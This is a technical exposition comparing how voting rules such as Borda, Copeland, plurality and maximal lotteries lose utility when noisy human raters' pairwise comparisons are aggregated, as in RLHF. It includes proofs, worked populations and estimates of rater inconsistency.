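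D*A(w) ≥ A(x*) − A(o).

Putting inequalities 1 and 3 into the second condition gives

D*A(w) ≥ A(o).

Now either A(o) is at least half of A(x*), and the second line shows that D*A(w) is at least A(x*)/2, or A(o) is less than half of A(x*), and the first line shows the same. The ratio A(x*)/A(w) is therefore at most

2D*(β) = β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is 5.07 at β = 5 and hardly differs from β after that. (Adding the two lines gives the same result without splitting the case.) Alipour and Goyal prove an identical bound for the Copeland rule, which counts majority victories.

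Alipour and Goyal assume full Plackett–Luce rankings, in which every alternative is compared with every other equally often, while Gölz and colleagues draw the pairs from μ. Both bounds still apply to Borda under any μ because, as Alipour and Goyal point out, their inequalities hold for each opponent separately and therefore for any weighting of the opponents.

The squared bound, (D*)², is smaller than the doubled bound, 2D*, when D* is below 2, which is the case for β below about 3.8. Above that, the doubled bound is smaller. At β = 2 the squared bound is 1.72 and the doubled bound is 2.63, while at β = 10 they are 25.0 and 10.0. They differ because the proof of the squared bound gives the opponents' average utility a weight of D* − 1, and the proof of the doubled bound gives it a weight of 1. As raters become very noisy and β falls to zero, the squared bound approaches 1, so Borda becomes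 almost perfect with unlimited data. The doubled bound cannot show this because it never falls below 2.

### Two ties in a row

To show that Borda really can do worse than maximal lotteries, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which one tie hides the difference between the Borda winner and a decoy, and another tie hides the difference between the decoy and the best alternative. There are three alternatives: the best one, a, the decoy, b, and the eventual winner, c. The population contains three types of rater, and the construction has an adjustable number γ between 0 and 1. With β = 5, γ = 0.416 and small utilities of 0.01 and 0.0101 for c, it looks like this:

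| Raters | Share | u(a) | u(b) | u(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of b | 2.47% | 0.584 | 1 | 0 |
| Supporters of a | 1.95% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Everyone else | 95.58% | 0 | 0 | 0.0101 |
| Average utility | | 0.0339 | 0.0247 | 0.0098 |

The contest between b and c is the minority–majority tie that limits every voting rule, and b is the minority's favourite. The extra 0.0001 of utility that the largest group gets from c breaks the tie, so c wins 50.012 per cent of comparisons even though b's average utility is 2.51 times that of c.

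Alternatives a and b tie exactly. Supporters of b value a at 1 − γ = 0.584 and choose b over a 88.9 per cent of the time. Supporters of a choose a 99.3 per cent of the time, so fewer of them are needed to balance the votes. Everyone else values both at 0 and chooses between them at random. Both groups of supporters get utility from a, but only b's supporters get utility from b, so a's average utility is 1.37 times b's.

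Together, the two hidden differences make a 2.51 × 1.37 = 3.44 times as good as c. A maximal lottery loses at most a factor of 2.53 on any population with this β.

In general, the number of supporters of a for each supporter of b is

F(γ) = (σ(βγ) − 1/2)/(σ(β) − 1/2).

This is the lead that a difference in utility of γ produces, as a fraction of the lead that the largest possible difference produces. Each supporter of b contributes 1 − γ to the total utility of a, and each supporter of a contributes 1, so the second tie hides a factor of

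1 − γ + F(γ).

As the utilities of c approach zero, the welfare ratio between the alternatives in the first tie approaches D*, so Borda's distortion is at least D* times this expression for every γ.

The factor is largest at an intermediate γ. When γ is small, the supporters of b like a almost as much as b, but their votes between the two are close to random, so a tie takes only a few supporters of a. When γ is large, a tie takes more supporters of a, but a is worth little to the supporters of b. At β = 5, the factor is 1.15 for γ = 0.1, peaks at 1.37 near γ = 0.416, and falls to 1.25 for γ = 0.7.

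The maximum is always above 1, because σ is curved, and below 2. It approaches 2 as noise disappears, because very reliable raters choose b over a almost every time even if the difference is small, so γ can be close to 0 while F(γ) is close to 1. Gölz and colleagues show this with γ = ln(β + 1)/β, which gives a lower bound of (1 − o(1))β, meaning that the ratio of the bound to β approaches 1 as β grows.

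### How c comes to win

The two ties show that c can beat b while being much worse than a, but they do not by themselves make c the Borda winner. In direct comparisons, a beats c 50.86 per cent of the time. If μ samples the three alternatives equally often, a has the highest Borda score, so Borda chooses the best alternative.

The result changes when almost every opponent is b. Against b, a scores exactly 50 per cent and c scores slightly more. If b makes up 99 per cent of μ and the other two make up 0.5 per cent each, c scores 50.0075 per cent, a scores 50.0043 per cent and b scores just under 50 per cent, so Borda picks c. At these utilities, c wins only if b makes up more than 98.6 per cent of μ.

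The margin of 0.003 percentage points is far too small to matter in practice. Nearly four billion comparisons would be needed to put it two standard errors from zero, not counting draws that pair b with itself. The stakes are also small, since a is better than c by only 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. Alipour and Goyal see it as a weakness of the framework that raters compare alternatives by the difference in utility, while distortion evaluates the result by a ratio. An alternative that is very bad by the ratio can therefore still receive many votes.

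Borda's disadvantage does not depend on such extreme numbers, though. Keep β = 5 and γ = 0.416, but let c be worth 0.1 to the supporters of a and 0.12 to everyone else:

| Raters | Share | u(a) | u(b) | u(c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of b | 19.9% | 0.584 | 1 | 0 |
| Supporters of a | 15.7% | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Everyone else | 64.4% | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Average utility | | 0.273 | 0.199 | 0.093 |

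Now c beats b in 51.5 per cent of comparisons and loses to a in 57.2 per cent. If b makes up 90 per cent of μ, the Borda scores are 50.98 per cent for c and 50.36 per cent for a, a gap of two standard errors after about 95,000 comparisons. The best alternative is better than c, the Borda winner, by 0.18, or a factor of 2.93. This loss is still larger than maximal lotteries can incur on any population at this noise level.

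In both populations, every maximal lottery gives c zero probability. Any lottery that sometimes picked c would lose to a on average, because a beats c and ties with b. Borda uses the same win rates but weights them by μ, which puts almost no weight on the result of a against c. The comparisons contain enough information to avoid Borda's additional loss, which comes from how the rule combines the win rates.

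Sampling all alternatives equally often does not reliably protect Borda. Alipour and Goyal note that adding identical copies of an alternative, called clones in voting theory, has the same effect as sampling it more often. Eighteen copies of b, each sampled as often as a or c, would make up 90 per cent of the opponents and produce the same Borda scores as in the second population. In the first population, 145 copies would be enough to make c win. Copies do not change the outcome of a maximal lottery, because they can only split the probability that the original would have received.

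Gölz and colleagues also use clones to extend their three-alternative construction to any larger number of alternatives. They split an alternative into copies that share its probability under μ. This leaves the average utilities and Borda scores unchanged, so adding alternatives does not remove the problem.

Both conditions are plausible with language models. A model can produce many answers to one question that differ only in wording, and if raters value them equally, they count as clones. Gölz and colleagues give Chatbot Arena as a real example of skewed sampling. This public leaderboard, where users compare answers from two anonymous language models, deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often than others. These conditions alone don't make the worst case likely, because it also requires a population with groups of the right sizes and preferences.

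### The two rules side by side

The following table gives the distortion of maximal lotteries, the lower bound for Borda with the best choice of γ, and the smaller of the two upper bounds.

| β | Maximal lotteries | Borda, at least | Borda, at most | Best γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 (squared) | 0.565 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 (squared) | 0.534 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 5.07 (doubled) | 0.416 |
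| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 10.00 (doubled) | 0.289 |

For noisy raters, the choice between the rules hardly affects the worst case. At β = 1, Borda's lower bound is only 3 per cent above the distortion of maximal lotteries, compared with 37 per cent at β = 5 and 61 per cent at β = 10. (A figure caption in the preprint by Gölz and colleagues says that maximal lotteries have the worse distortion for every β, but their theorem proves the opposite.)

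*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 paper by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao that Brodkey and colleagues cite, continues the work on these bounds. Its subtitle describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". The paper is relevant to Borda because RLHF's reward model ranks alternatives by their Borda scores when it is fitted to pairs drawn from μ.

### The lower bound is exact

The two upper bounds above leave a gap, but we can close it by using the same facts about w and x* with different weights. Let K be the largest value of 1 − γ + F(γ), so that the lower bound is K·D*. Let r, s and v be a single rater's utilities for w, x* and an opponent y. Then

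s ≤ K·D*·r − K·F(r − v) + F(s − v).

Averaging this over all raters, and over opponents drawn from μ, gives

A(x*) ≤ K·D*·A(w) − [K(B(w) − 1/2) − (B(x*) − 1/2)]/(σ(β) − 1/2).

The expression in square brackets cannot be negative, because K is at least 1 and B(w) is at least both 1/2 and B(x*). Therefore A(x*) is at most K·D*·A(w), which matches the lower bound.

It remains to prove the inequality for one rater. The slope of F is never more than D*, and F(−v) = −F(v), so F(r − v) ≤ D*r − F(v). This leaves us to show that

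s + F(v − s) ≤ K·F(v).

If s is at least v, then F(s − v) is at least s − v, because F lies above the straight line from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is therefore at most v, which is at most F(v).

If s < v, we can fix the difference d = v − s and let v vary between d and 1. The right-hand side minus the left-hand side is K·F(v) − v + d − F(d), which is concave in v. At v = 1 it equals K − (1 − d + F(d)), which is nonnegative by the definition of K. At v = d it equals (K − 1)F(d), which is also nonnegative. A concave function that is nonnegative at both ends of an interval is nonnegative throughout it, so the inequality holds.

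The "at least" column of the table therefore gives Borda's exact distortion when μ can be any sampling distribution, although a particular μ may allow a better guarantee. For large β, the exact value is close to β − (ln(2β) + 1)/2, so the gap between it and β grows logarithmically. At β = 100, the distortion is 96.9 for Borda and 50 for maximal lotteries.

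## Copeland, plurality and other rules under the same noise

Borda can have higher distortion than maximal lotteries because it weights an alternative's win rate against each opponent by that opponent's probability under the sampling distribution μ. The Copeland rule does not use μ. It picks the alternative that beats the most others by majority, breaking ties by a fixed order. But it treats a win with 51 per cent of the comparisons the same as a win with 99 per cent, which makes its worst-case distortion exactly as high as Borda's.

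Alipour and Goyal analyse Copeland and four rules that use raters' first and last places: plurality, random dictator, plurality veto and a pruned version of plurality veto. Those four need raters to rank all m alternatives, or at least name a favourite, so isolated pairwise comparisons are not enough. The rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, and the number of raters again goes to infinity.

### Copeland discards the margins

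Let w be the Copeland winner and x* the best alternative. Leaving exact ties aside, either w beats x*, or w beats some alternative y that beats x*. Otherwise x* would beat w and everything w beats, and so have more victories than w.

If w beats x*, the ratio of their average utilities is at most D*(β). If there is a y between them, w does at least as well against y as x* does, and the inequalities from the Borda proof apply to this single opponent:

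D*A(w) ≥ A(x*) − A(y) and D*A(w) ≥ A(y).

Adding them gives Alipour and Goyal's upper bound, A(x*) ≤ 2D*A(w), for any number of alternatives. The sharper inequality that gave Borda's exact distortion also works here, because it requires only that w wins at least half of its comparisons with y and that x* wins at most half. It lowers the bound to K·D*(β), where K is again the largest value of 1 − γ + F(γ). At β = 5, this bound is 3.48.

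For the lower bound of (1 − ε)β at large β, Alipour and Goyal use three alternatives whose majorities form a cycle. One of the populations that misled Borda shows how this works. At β = 5, the average utilities were 0.273 for a, 0.199 for b and 0.093 for c, and a and b tied. Raise b's utility very slightly for the largest group, so that b beats a. The victories are now:

| Winner | Loser | Winner's share |
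|---|---|---|
| c | b | 51.5% |
| b | a | just over 50% |
| a | c | 57.2% |

Each alternative has one victory. If the tie-breaking order puts c first, Copeland picks c, although a is 2.93 times as good as c. The maximal lottery uses the margins of victory and gives about 83 per cent of the probability to b, 17 per cent to a and almost none to c.

Copeland can make this mistake even without a tie. Suppose there are three near-copies of b that beat one another in a cycle. Then c wins outright with three victories, while each copy has two (over a and one other copy) and a has one. More extreme populations of the same kind bring the ratio arbitrarily close to K·D*(β), so Copeland and Borda have exactly the same distortion.

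### Plurality and vote splitting

Alipour and Goyal show that plurality, which counts only first places, has a distortion of at least

min(e^β, m)/(2 + ε) − 1

for any ε > 0, when m is at least 4 and β at least ln 4. The population behind this bound has two kinds of rater. A small minority give a utility of 1 to one alternative, w, and 0 to everything else. The majority do the opposite, giving 0 to w and 1 to each of the other m − 1 alternatives.

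Take 100 alternatives, β = 5 and a minority of 2 per cent. A minority rater ranks w first with probability e^5/(e^5 + 99), or 60 per cent. The majority almost never rank w first, but they spread their first places over 99 equally good alternatives:

| | First places | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1.21% | 0.02 |
| each other alternative | 1.00% | 0.98 |

Plurality picks w, which is worse by a factor of 49 than the alternatives it defeats. In pairwise comparisons, w gets only 2.6 per cent of the votes against each of them, so Borda, Copeland and maximal lotteries all reject it.

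We can make the minority smaller until w only just wins. The ratio of average utilities then approaches (1 + (m − 1)e^β)/(e^β + m − 1), which at β = 5 gives:

| Alternatives | Smallest minority that elects w | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 1.66% | 59 |
| 1,000 | 0.77% | 129 |
| 10,000 | 0.68% | 146 |

The ratio levels off at e^β, or 148. With very many alternatives, even w's supporters usually rank something else first by mistake, because each of the others has a small chance of coming first. The limit is e^β because a minority rater is still e^β times as likely to choose w as any other given alternative.

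Plurality's distortion therefore stays bounded as m increases. Alipour and Goyal prove an upper bound of e^(2β)/β for any number of alternatives, and a smaller one of about m·e^β/ln m when m is small compared with e^β. At β = 5, e^(2β)/β is about 4,400, far above the 148 that vote splitting can produce. But even 148 is nearly 60 times the distortion of maximal lotteries at this noise level.

Plurality, like the pairwise rules, improves as raters become noisier. The denominator in a rater's first-place probabilities lies between m and m·e^β, and the slope of e^(βu) lies between β and β·e^β. If w has at least as many first places as x*, these bounds imply that A(x*) is at most e^(2β) times A(w). This factor is 1.22 at β = 0.1 and approaches 1 as β falls to zero.

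### Random dictator

The random dictator rule draws one rater at random and picks that rater's first choice, so each alternative's probability equals its share of first places. Alipour and Goyal prove that its distortion is at most m·e^β, because even a rater who gives x* utility 0 and everything else utility 1 ranks x* first with probability at least 1/(m·e^β). The rule therefore picks x* with at least that probability.

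Their lower bound approaches m − 1 as β grows, and it comes from a population with a compromise that everyone likes. Suppose 100 equal groups each have their own favourite, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and one further alternative is worth 0.9 to everyone. The compromise has an average utility of 0.9, and each favourite has 0.01. Very reliable raters name their favourite nearly every time, so the rule delivers an average utility of about 0.01, about a ninetieth of what the compromise would give.

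Noise helps in this example. At β = 5, raters mistake the compromise for their favourite so often that it receives 27 per cent of the first places, and the ratio falls to 3.6. But other populations produce a loss of about m at every noise level. Suppose that one rater in 10,000 gives a utility of 1 to x* and that all other utilities are 0, so everyone else chooses at random. With 100 alternatives and β = 5, x* receives 1.006 per cent of the first places, so the random dictator rule delivers about a hundredth of the best average utility. Plurality elects x* in this population, because a slight lead is enough with unlimited data.

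Random dictator is an exception to the pattern that distortion approaches 1 as noise grows. Its distortion approaches m, because the winner is almost random when first choices are. Noise lowers the distortion of the other rules only because they are certain to elect an alternative with a reliable lead, even a tiny one.

### Plurality veto

Plurality veto is meant to correct vote splitting by also using last places. Each rater puts a token on their favourite alternative. The raters then take turns removing one token from the alternative they rank lowest among those that still have tokens, and the alternative with the last remaining token wins. The pruned version first drops alternatives with very few first places. Alipour and Goyal note that, without noise, the pruned version has the best possible order of distortion among deterministic rules for both utilities and distances.

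With noise, they prove that the distortion of both versions is at least β·ln(m)/6. The bound requires m ≥ 10 alternatives and 2 ln β + 2 ln ln m ≤ β ≤ m/(3 ln m). For 400 alternatives, it holds at least from β = 7.8 to β = 22.2.

An example with m = 400 and β = 10 shows where the loss comes from. Half of the raters give the best alternative, x*, a utility of 0 and every other alternative 0.033. Each rater in the other half gives 0.5 to x*, 1 to six other alternatives, and 0 to the rest. These sets of six vary between raters so that every alternative except x* appears in the same number of sets. The average utility is 0.25 for x* and 0.024 for every other alternative, a ratio of 10.3.

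x* beats every other alternative in pairwise comparisons with about 70 per cent of the votes. But it receives only 0.15 per cent of the first places, because half of the raters slightly dislike it and nearly all the others prefer six alternatives to it. It also receives at least 0.62 per cent of the last places. Each rater who ranks x* last removes one of its tokens if any remain, so x* runs out and loses.

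The last places come from raters who hardly care. If one of them compares x* with a single alternative, x* wins 42 per cent of the time. But the Plackett–Luce model fills a full ranking from the top, so x* comes last if it is passed over 399 times in a row. Its slight disadvantage at each step adds up, making it five times as likely to come last as it would be by chance. Pruning does not help, because x* has enough first places to avoid being removed.

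### What separates the rules

The following table compares the rules at β = 10 with 400 alternatives. The figures for maximal lotteries, Borda and Copeland are exact worst cases over any number of alternatives (and, for Borda, any μ). The other figures are lower bounds from the populations above.

| Rule | Information used | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Maximal lotteries | all win rates | 5.0 |
| Borda | win rates, averaged over opponents | 8.0 |
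| Copeland | the winner of each pair | 8.0 |
| Plurality veto | first and last places | at least 10.3 |
| Plurality | first places | at least 392 |
| Random dictator | one rater's first place | at least about 400 |

The probability that a rater prefers x to y in a pairwise comparison depends only on that rater's utilities for x and y, so the linearisation lemma holds with the same two slopes for any number of alternatives m. But whether a rater ranks an alternative first or last depends on all m alternatives. First places can therefore be split among several good alternatives, and a slightly unpopular alternative can be ranked last by raters who barely dislike it.

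Even so, the table gives little reason to dismiss plurality veto when there are only a few hundred alternatives. At that size, its known loss is less than a third greater than Copeland's, and ln m grows slowly. But Alipour and Goyal prove no upper bound for it, so its true distortion may be much higher. The case against plurality and random dictator is far stronger.

### What randomising is worth

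Maximal lotteries use the win rates differently from Borda and Copeland, and they may return a lottery. Alipour and Goyal prove that, for large β, any deterministic rule limited to rounded win rates has distortion of at least (5/8 − ε)β. This lower bound shows part of the effect of randomising. It applies to Copeland, which needs to know only whether each win rate is above or below 50 per cent.

Suppose three alternatives beat one another in a cycle with equal rounded win rates. A rule of this kind can then tell them apart only by name, and because it is deterministic, it always picks the same name. Rotating the names through the roles of best, middle and worst alternative gives three versions of the population with the same rounded table, so in one of them the rule picks the worst alternative.

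It remains to find a population where the worst alternative is very bad. With β = 100, the following one gives each winner in the cycle 51 per cent of the comparisons:

| Share of raters | u(best) | u(middle) | u(worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.7% | 1 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| 90.6% | 0 | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Average utility | 0.088 | 0.057 | 0.0015 |

The worst alternative beats the middle one, the middle one beats the best, and the best beats the worst. A deterministic rule can therefore have a distortion of 57 here, while maximal lotteries have a distortion of at most 50 on any population at this β.

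The same population gives the constant 5/8 as the margins of victory shrink. If each winner has a share of 1/2 + γ for small γ, the two minorities make up about 6γ and 4γ of the raters, and the worst alternative is worth about 16γ/β to those who like it. The ratio of the best average utility to the worst approaches 10γ/(16γ/β) = 5β/8.

The maximal lottery gives each alternative a probability of one third and so loses only a factor of 1.8 on average. It picks the worst alternative in a third of the draws, which matters if the choice is made once and cannot be undone. *Breaking the Metric Voting Distortion Barrier* points out that people dislike leaving important decisions to chance for this reason, but that a lottery can also describe shares, such as the division of a budget among projects.

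The restriction to rounded win rates stops a deterministic rule from using exact counts as a source of randomness. With exact counts, a rule could compute a maximal lottery from half of the raters and draw the winner using the last digits of a count from the other half. It would be formally deterministic, but with unlimited data it would match D*(β), because those digits would be effectively random.

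Alipour and Goyal leave open the best distortion a deterministic rule can achieve. For rules that use only rounded win rates, the best distortion is between about 0.625β and about β when β is large, and Copeland gives the upper bound. Another rule of this kind may improve on Copeland, but it cannot match maximal lotteries.

### When costs are distances

The ranking of the rules also depends on how we measure what raters gain or lose. In the metric setting, where the cost of an alternative to a rater is the rater's distance from it, distortion is the worst-case ratio of the average cost under a rule to the lowest average cost possible.

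Goyal and Sarmasarkar add noise by letting a rater at distances d(x) and d(y) prefer x with probability

d(y)^θ/(d(x)^θ + d(y)^θ),

where θ plays the part of β: a larger θ means less noise. This probability depends on the ratio of the distances, while Bradley–Terry choices depend on the difference in utility. Goyal and Sarmasarkar chose the ratio so that doubling every distance would leave the choices unchanged, a property they call scale-freeness. Metric distortion without noise already has this property.

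| Rule | Metric distortion without noise | With noise (θ > 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | at most a constant for each θ |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | of order m^(1 − 2/θ) if θ > 2, otherwise constant |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | of order m |
| Plurality veto | 3 | at least of order m^(1/(θ + 1)) |
| Random dictator | 3 | at least 1 + (m − 1)^(1/θ)/2 |

Noise hurts the rules based on first and last places too. Random dictator has lower distortion than Copeland without noise, but at θ = 2 its distortion is at least 6 with 101 alternatives, while Copeland's is at most 2 for any number of alternatives. Vote splitting is again the cause. A rater at a distance of 0.1 from one alternative and 0.9 from each of a hundred others prefers the near one to any single rival 99 per cent of the time, yet ranks one of the hundred first 55 per cent of the time.

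However, Borda and Copeland no longer tie. An example of the type Goyal and Sarmasarkar use for their lower bound shows why. Let θ = 4 and m = 10,000. Of every 400 raters, 399 are at the same point as the best alternative, x*, and at distance 1 from another alternative, w. The remaining rater is at distance 10 from x* and 9 from w. The other 9,998 alternatives are at distance 10 from every rater.

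The large group always prefers x* to w, so x* beats w by a huge majority. But w wins 99.99 per cent of this group's comparisons against the distant alternatives, almost as many as x*, so each of these raters gives x* only about two more victories than w over a full set of opponents. The few distant raters slightly prefer w to everything else. Because this preference applies in nearly 10,000 comparisons, each of them gives w about 1,040 more victories than x*. Borda therefore picks w, whose average cost is about 41 times that of x*, while Copeland picks x* because it beats every other alternative.

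This kind of loss cannot become as large in the utility model. There, an alternative that beats worthless alternatives almost every time must have substantial utility for most raters, so it cannot be many times worse than the best one. In the metric model, w only has to be much closer to the raters than the distant alternatives are, and its cost can still be many times the near-zero cost of x*.

By contrast, randomising helps in both models. In *The Metric Distortion of Randomized Social Choice Functions*, Frank and Lederer (2025) consider rules that use only the winner of each pairwise comparison. Without noise, the best metric distortion is 5 for deterministic rules of this kind and 4 for randomised ones. With the exact vote shares, maximal lotteries achieve their optimal distortion of 3.

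Rules that use the full rankings can achieve even lower distortion. The best deterministic ones, including plurality veto, also have a distortion of 3, but Shah's *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* gives a randomised rule that achieves 2.1441. Full rankings therefore allow lower distortion than win rates when costs are distances and raters make no errors. Plurality veto is one of the best deterministic rules under those conditions, but it performs poorly when raters are noisy.

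Copeland's guarantee does not depend on m in either model with noise, and Alipour and Goyal consider it close to the best of both worlds among deterministic rules. They also warn against relying too heavily on the metric results, because spatial models fit real electorates badly, as political scientists have known since the 1960s. If utilities are bounded, as in the Bradley–Terry results, there is no worst-case reason to prefer Copeland to Borda.

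## Noise level, utility scale and sample size

The comparisons of voting rules so far have held β fixed and assumed unlimited data, but in practice nobody knows β exactly and every dataset is finite.

### The two limits

For very noisy raters, Borda and maximal lotteries are almost equally good. Expanding D*(β) for small β gives

D*(β) = 1 + β²/12 − β⁴/720 + …

The β²/12 comes from the cubic term in the expansion of the choice curve, σ(t) − 1/2 = t/4 − t³/48 + …. A rater with the largest possible preference moves the win rate less per unit of utility than a nearly indifferent rater does, by a fraction of about β²/12.

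Borda's exact distortion is K·D*(β), where K is the largest value of 1 − γ + F(γ). For small β, F(γ) − γ is close to (β²/12)γ(1 − γ²), which peaks at γ = 1/√3, so Borda's distortion is about 1 + 0.115β², compared with about 1 + β²/6 for the squared bound D*(β)². At β = 0.5, the best alternative is at most 2.1 per cent better than a maximal lottery and at most 2.9 per cent better than the Borda winner.

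For large β, the distortion grows as β/2 for maximal lotteries and as β for Borda, so halving the noise roughly doubles the worst-case loss under either rule. Picking one of m alternatives uniformly at random gives at least 1/m of the best average utility, so its distortion is at most m. Random choice therefore has a better worst case than a majority vote between two alternatives once β exceeds about 3.8, and a better worst case than a maximal lottery over ten alternatives once β exceeds about 20. These thresholds are a poor reason to choose randomly, because a random choice between two alternatives loses half the available utility whenever one is worthless to everyone, while a majority vote does badly only when groups of particular sizes have particular preferences.

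### What a limited number of comparisons can show

At high noise, distortion near 1 requires enough comparisons to detect very small leads. Suppose every rater values x more highly than y by 0.2. At β = 0.1, x wins only 50.5 per cent of comparisons, and about 40,000 comparisons are needed for that win rate to be two standard errors above one half. About 400 are needed at β = 1 and about 20 at β = 5. For small β, the required number is close to 16/(β × difference)², so halving β multiplies it by four.

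Gölz and colleagues prove the same dependence for the whole rule. Suppose n raters each make d comparisons, and let μ_min be the smallest probability that the sampling distribution μ gives to any alternative. The expected average utility of a maximal lottery is then at least

A(x*)/D*(β) − O( (1/β) · √( log(mn) / (n · min{1, d·μ_min²}) ) ),

plus a second error term that shrinks faster as n grows. (The O hides a constant that does not depend on any of these quantities.) The factor 1/β appears because the rule estimates win rates, and a unit of utility moves a win rate by at most β/4. An error of one percentage point in a win rate is therefore worth at least 0.04/β in utility, which is 0.4 at β = 0.1. To keep the error in utility constant as β falls, n must grow about as 1/β².

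For Borda, Gölz and colleagues give a guarantee of A(x*)/D*(β)² with an error term that has 1/β² in place of 1/β. This term overstates the error for noisy raters, because the factor in their proof is 1/(β·D*(β)), which is about 1/β for small β and close to 2/β² only for large β. So when raters are noisy, both rules need a sample size proportional to 1/β².

More reliable raters reduce the data requirement only up to a point. For large β, the error term for maximal lotteries and the guaranteed utility, A(x*)/D*(β), both shrink as 1/β, so their ratio stays about the same.

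The term μ_min² reflects how rarely some pairs come up. With 100 equally sampled alternatives, any given pair comes up about once in 5,000 draws. A million comparisons then include about 200 of each pair, which gives each win rate a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Gölz and colleagues allow for raters who give the same answer every time they see the same pair, so asking each rater for more comparisons eventually stops adding information, and only new raters help.

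Borda has an advantage in sampling error because each Borda score pools all the comparisons that involve an alternative. In the example, that is about 20,000 comparisons per alternative, which gives a standard error of 0.35 percentage points if every comparison comes from a different rater. Gölz and colleagues' bound for Borda does not reflect most of this advantage because they add up the errors opponent by opponent. When raters are noisy and there are many alternatives, sampling error may matter more than the small difference in distortion, and Borda may be the better choice.

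With a fixed number of comparisons, some intermediate level of noise is best. Take the earlier population in which 68 per cent of raters mildly prefer x and 32 per cent strongly prefer y, which is slightly better on average. The chance that the majority chooses y is as follows:

| β | With 10,000 comparisons | With 1,000,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 51% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 86% | nearly 100% |
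| 1 | 91% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 7% | nearly 0% |
| 5 | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

More data rescues the rows with β of 1 or less. In the last two rows it only makes the wrong answer more certain.

### From error rates to β

It is hard to have an intuition about β, but easier to have one about mistakes. Let e be the probability that a rater chooses the worst possible alternative (utility 0) over the best possible one (utility 1). Then e = σ(−β), so β = ln((1 − e)/e). Substituting this into the formula for D* gives

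D* = ln((1 − e)/e) / (2(1 − 2e)).

| Error rate e | β | Maximal lotteries | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| 10% | 2.20 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 1% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 3.15 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 | 3.46 | 5.15 |

Once errors are rare, the distortion of maximal lotteries grows only logarithmically as raters become more careful. Making errors ten times rarer adds about 1.1 to the distortion, which is still only 6.9 with one error in a million.

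The error rate applies to a pair with the largest utility difference possible on a scale from 0 to 1, and most pairs are much closer than that. Choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in utility, so more noise has the same effect as smaller differences. Doubling the noise scale is equivalent to halving every difference, and raters who labelled a pair correctly 90 per cent of the time would then do so 75 per cent of the time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated raters to test a method that corrects a faulty reward function with comparisons. The method worked as well with 10 per cent more noise but did worse when the noise doubled. The labels all came from a single reward function, so the raters had no underlying disagreement that noise could help with.

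The value of β depends on the alternatives as well as the raters. Suppose β = 5, but no rater gives any available answer a utility above 0.4. If we stretch the utilities to fill the scale and reduce β to 2, the data and all the ratios stay the same, but the guarantee for maximal lotteries improves from 2.53 to 1.31.

### How consistent real raters are

The most direct way to measure noise is to ask the same person the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten participants, who compared pairs of chatbot responses and repeated the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 per cent when they had first rated one response "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had first rated it "slightly better".

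We can roughly convert these figures into Bradley–Terry terms. A rater who picks the better response with probability p, independently each time, gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73.9 per cent corresponds to p of about 85 per cent, which means β times the difference in utility is about 1.7. For "slightly better", p is about 71 per cent and β times the difference in utility is about 0.9.

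To calculate β itself, we would have to know how large a difference people mean by "much better". If they mean the whole utility scale, β is 1.7 and the distortion of maximal lotteries is 1.23. If they mean half the scale, β is 3.4 and the distortion is 1.82. If they mean three tenths of the scale, β is 5.7 and the distortion is 2.86. We cannot determine from the data which of these is right.

The sample is also very small. The percentages imply 46 comparisons in the first group and 29 in the second, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Participants could answer "about the same", so some of them may have switched to that answer rather than to the other response. Three days is also long enough for some people to change their minds, which would make them look noisier than they are.

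Larger datasets also contain a lot of inconsistency, though the evidence is less direct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person and counted scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting. The median rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and on about a third in PluriHarms. The prompts were not identical, so some of these differences may be deliberate.

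A fixed threshold of 15 points may also mean different things for different people. *PEBS* (2026), which proposes a way to calibrate scores for each rater, notes that raters use a scale from 0 to 100 differently. A model fitted to everyone's scores together describes an average rater who matches no individual. Pairwise comparisons avoid differences in how people use numbers, but they do not show how much each person cares.

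Agreement between different raters is much easier to measure, but it does not identify β because, like a win rate, it mixes errors with real disagreement. If two randomly chosen raters agree 73.9 per cent of the time, all raters might prefer x and make mistakes in about 15 per cent of comparisons, or about 15 per cent of raters might prefer y, with no one making mistakes.

Even asking a rater the same question repeatedly identifies β only if the rater's errors are independent. A rater who misjudged a pair once and then repeated the same answer would look perfectly consistent, whatever the value of β.

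### Where zero lies

Comparisons depend on differences in utility, while distortion is a ratio of average utilities. Adding the same amount to a rater's utility for every alternative therefore changes the distortion but not the rater's choices.

The effect can be large in the minority–majority population. With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the majority give 0 to a and 0.01 to b, and the average utility of a is 2.53 times that of b. Suppose every majority rater's utilities are 0.99 higher, so that a gets 0.99 and b gets 1. All utilities are still between 0 and 1, and the comparisons follow exactly the same distribution, but the average utilities of a and b are now 0.990 and 0.975, a ratio of 1.015. In both cases, choosing b instead of a lowers average utility by 0.015.

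Alipour and Goyal call distortion an "unstable" criterion because it depends on the ratio of utilities, while voters' comparisons depend on the difference. Suppose everyone gives one alternative a utility of 0.1 and another 0.01. The first is ten times as good, yet at β = 5 the second wins 39 per cent of comparisons. This mismatch does not arise in the metric model, because voters there compare distances by their ratio and distance has a natural zero.

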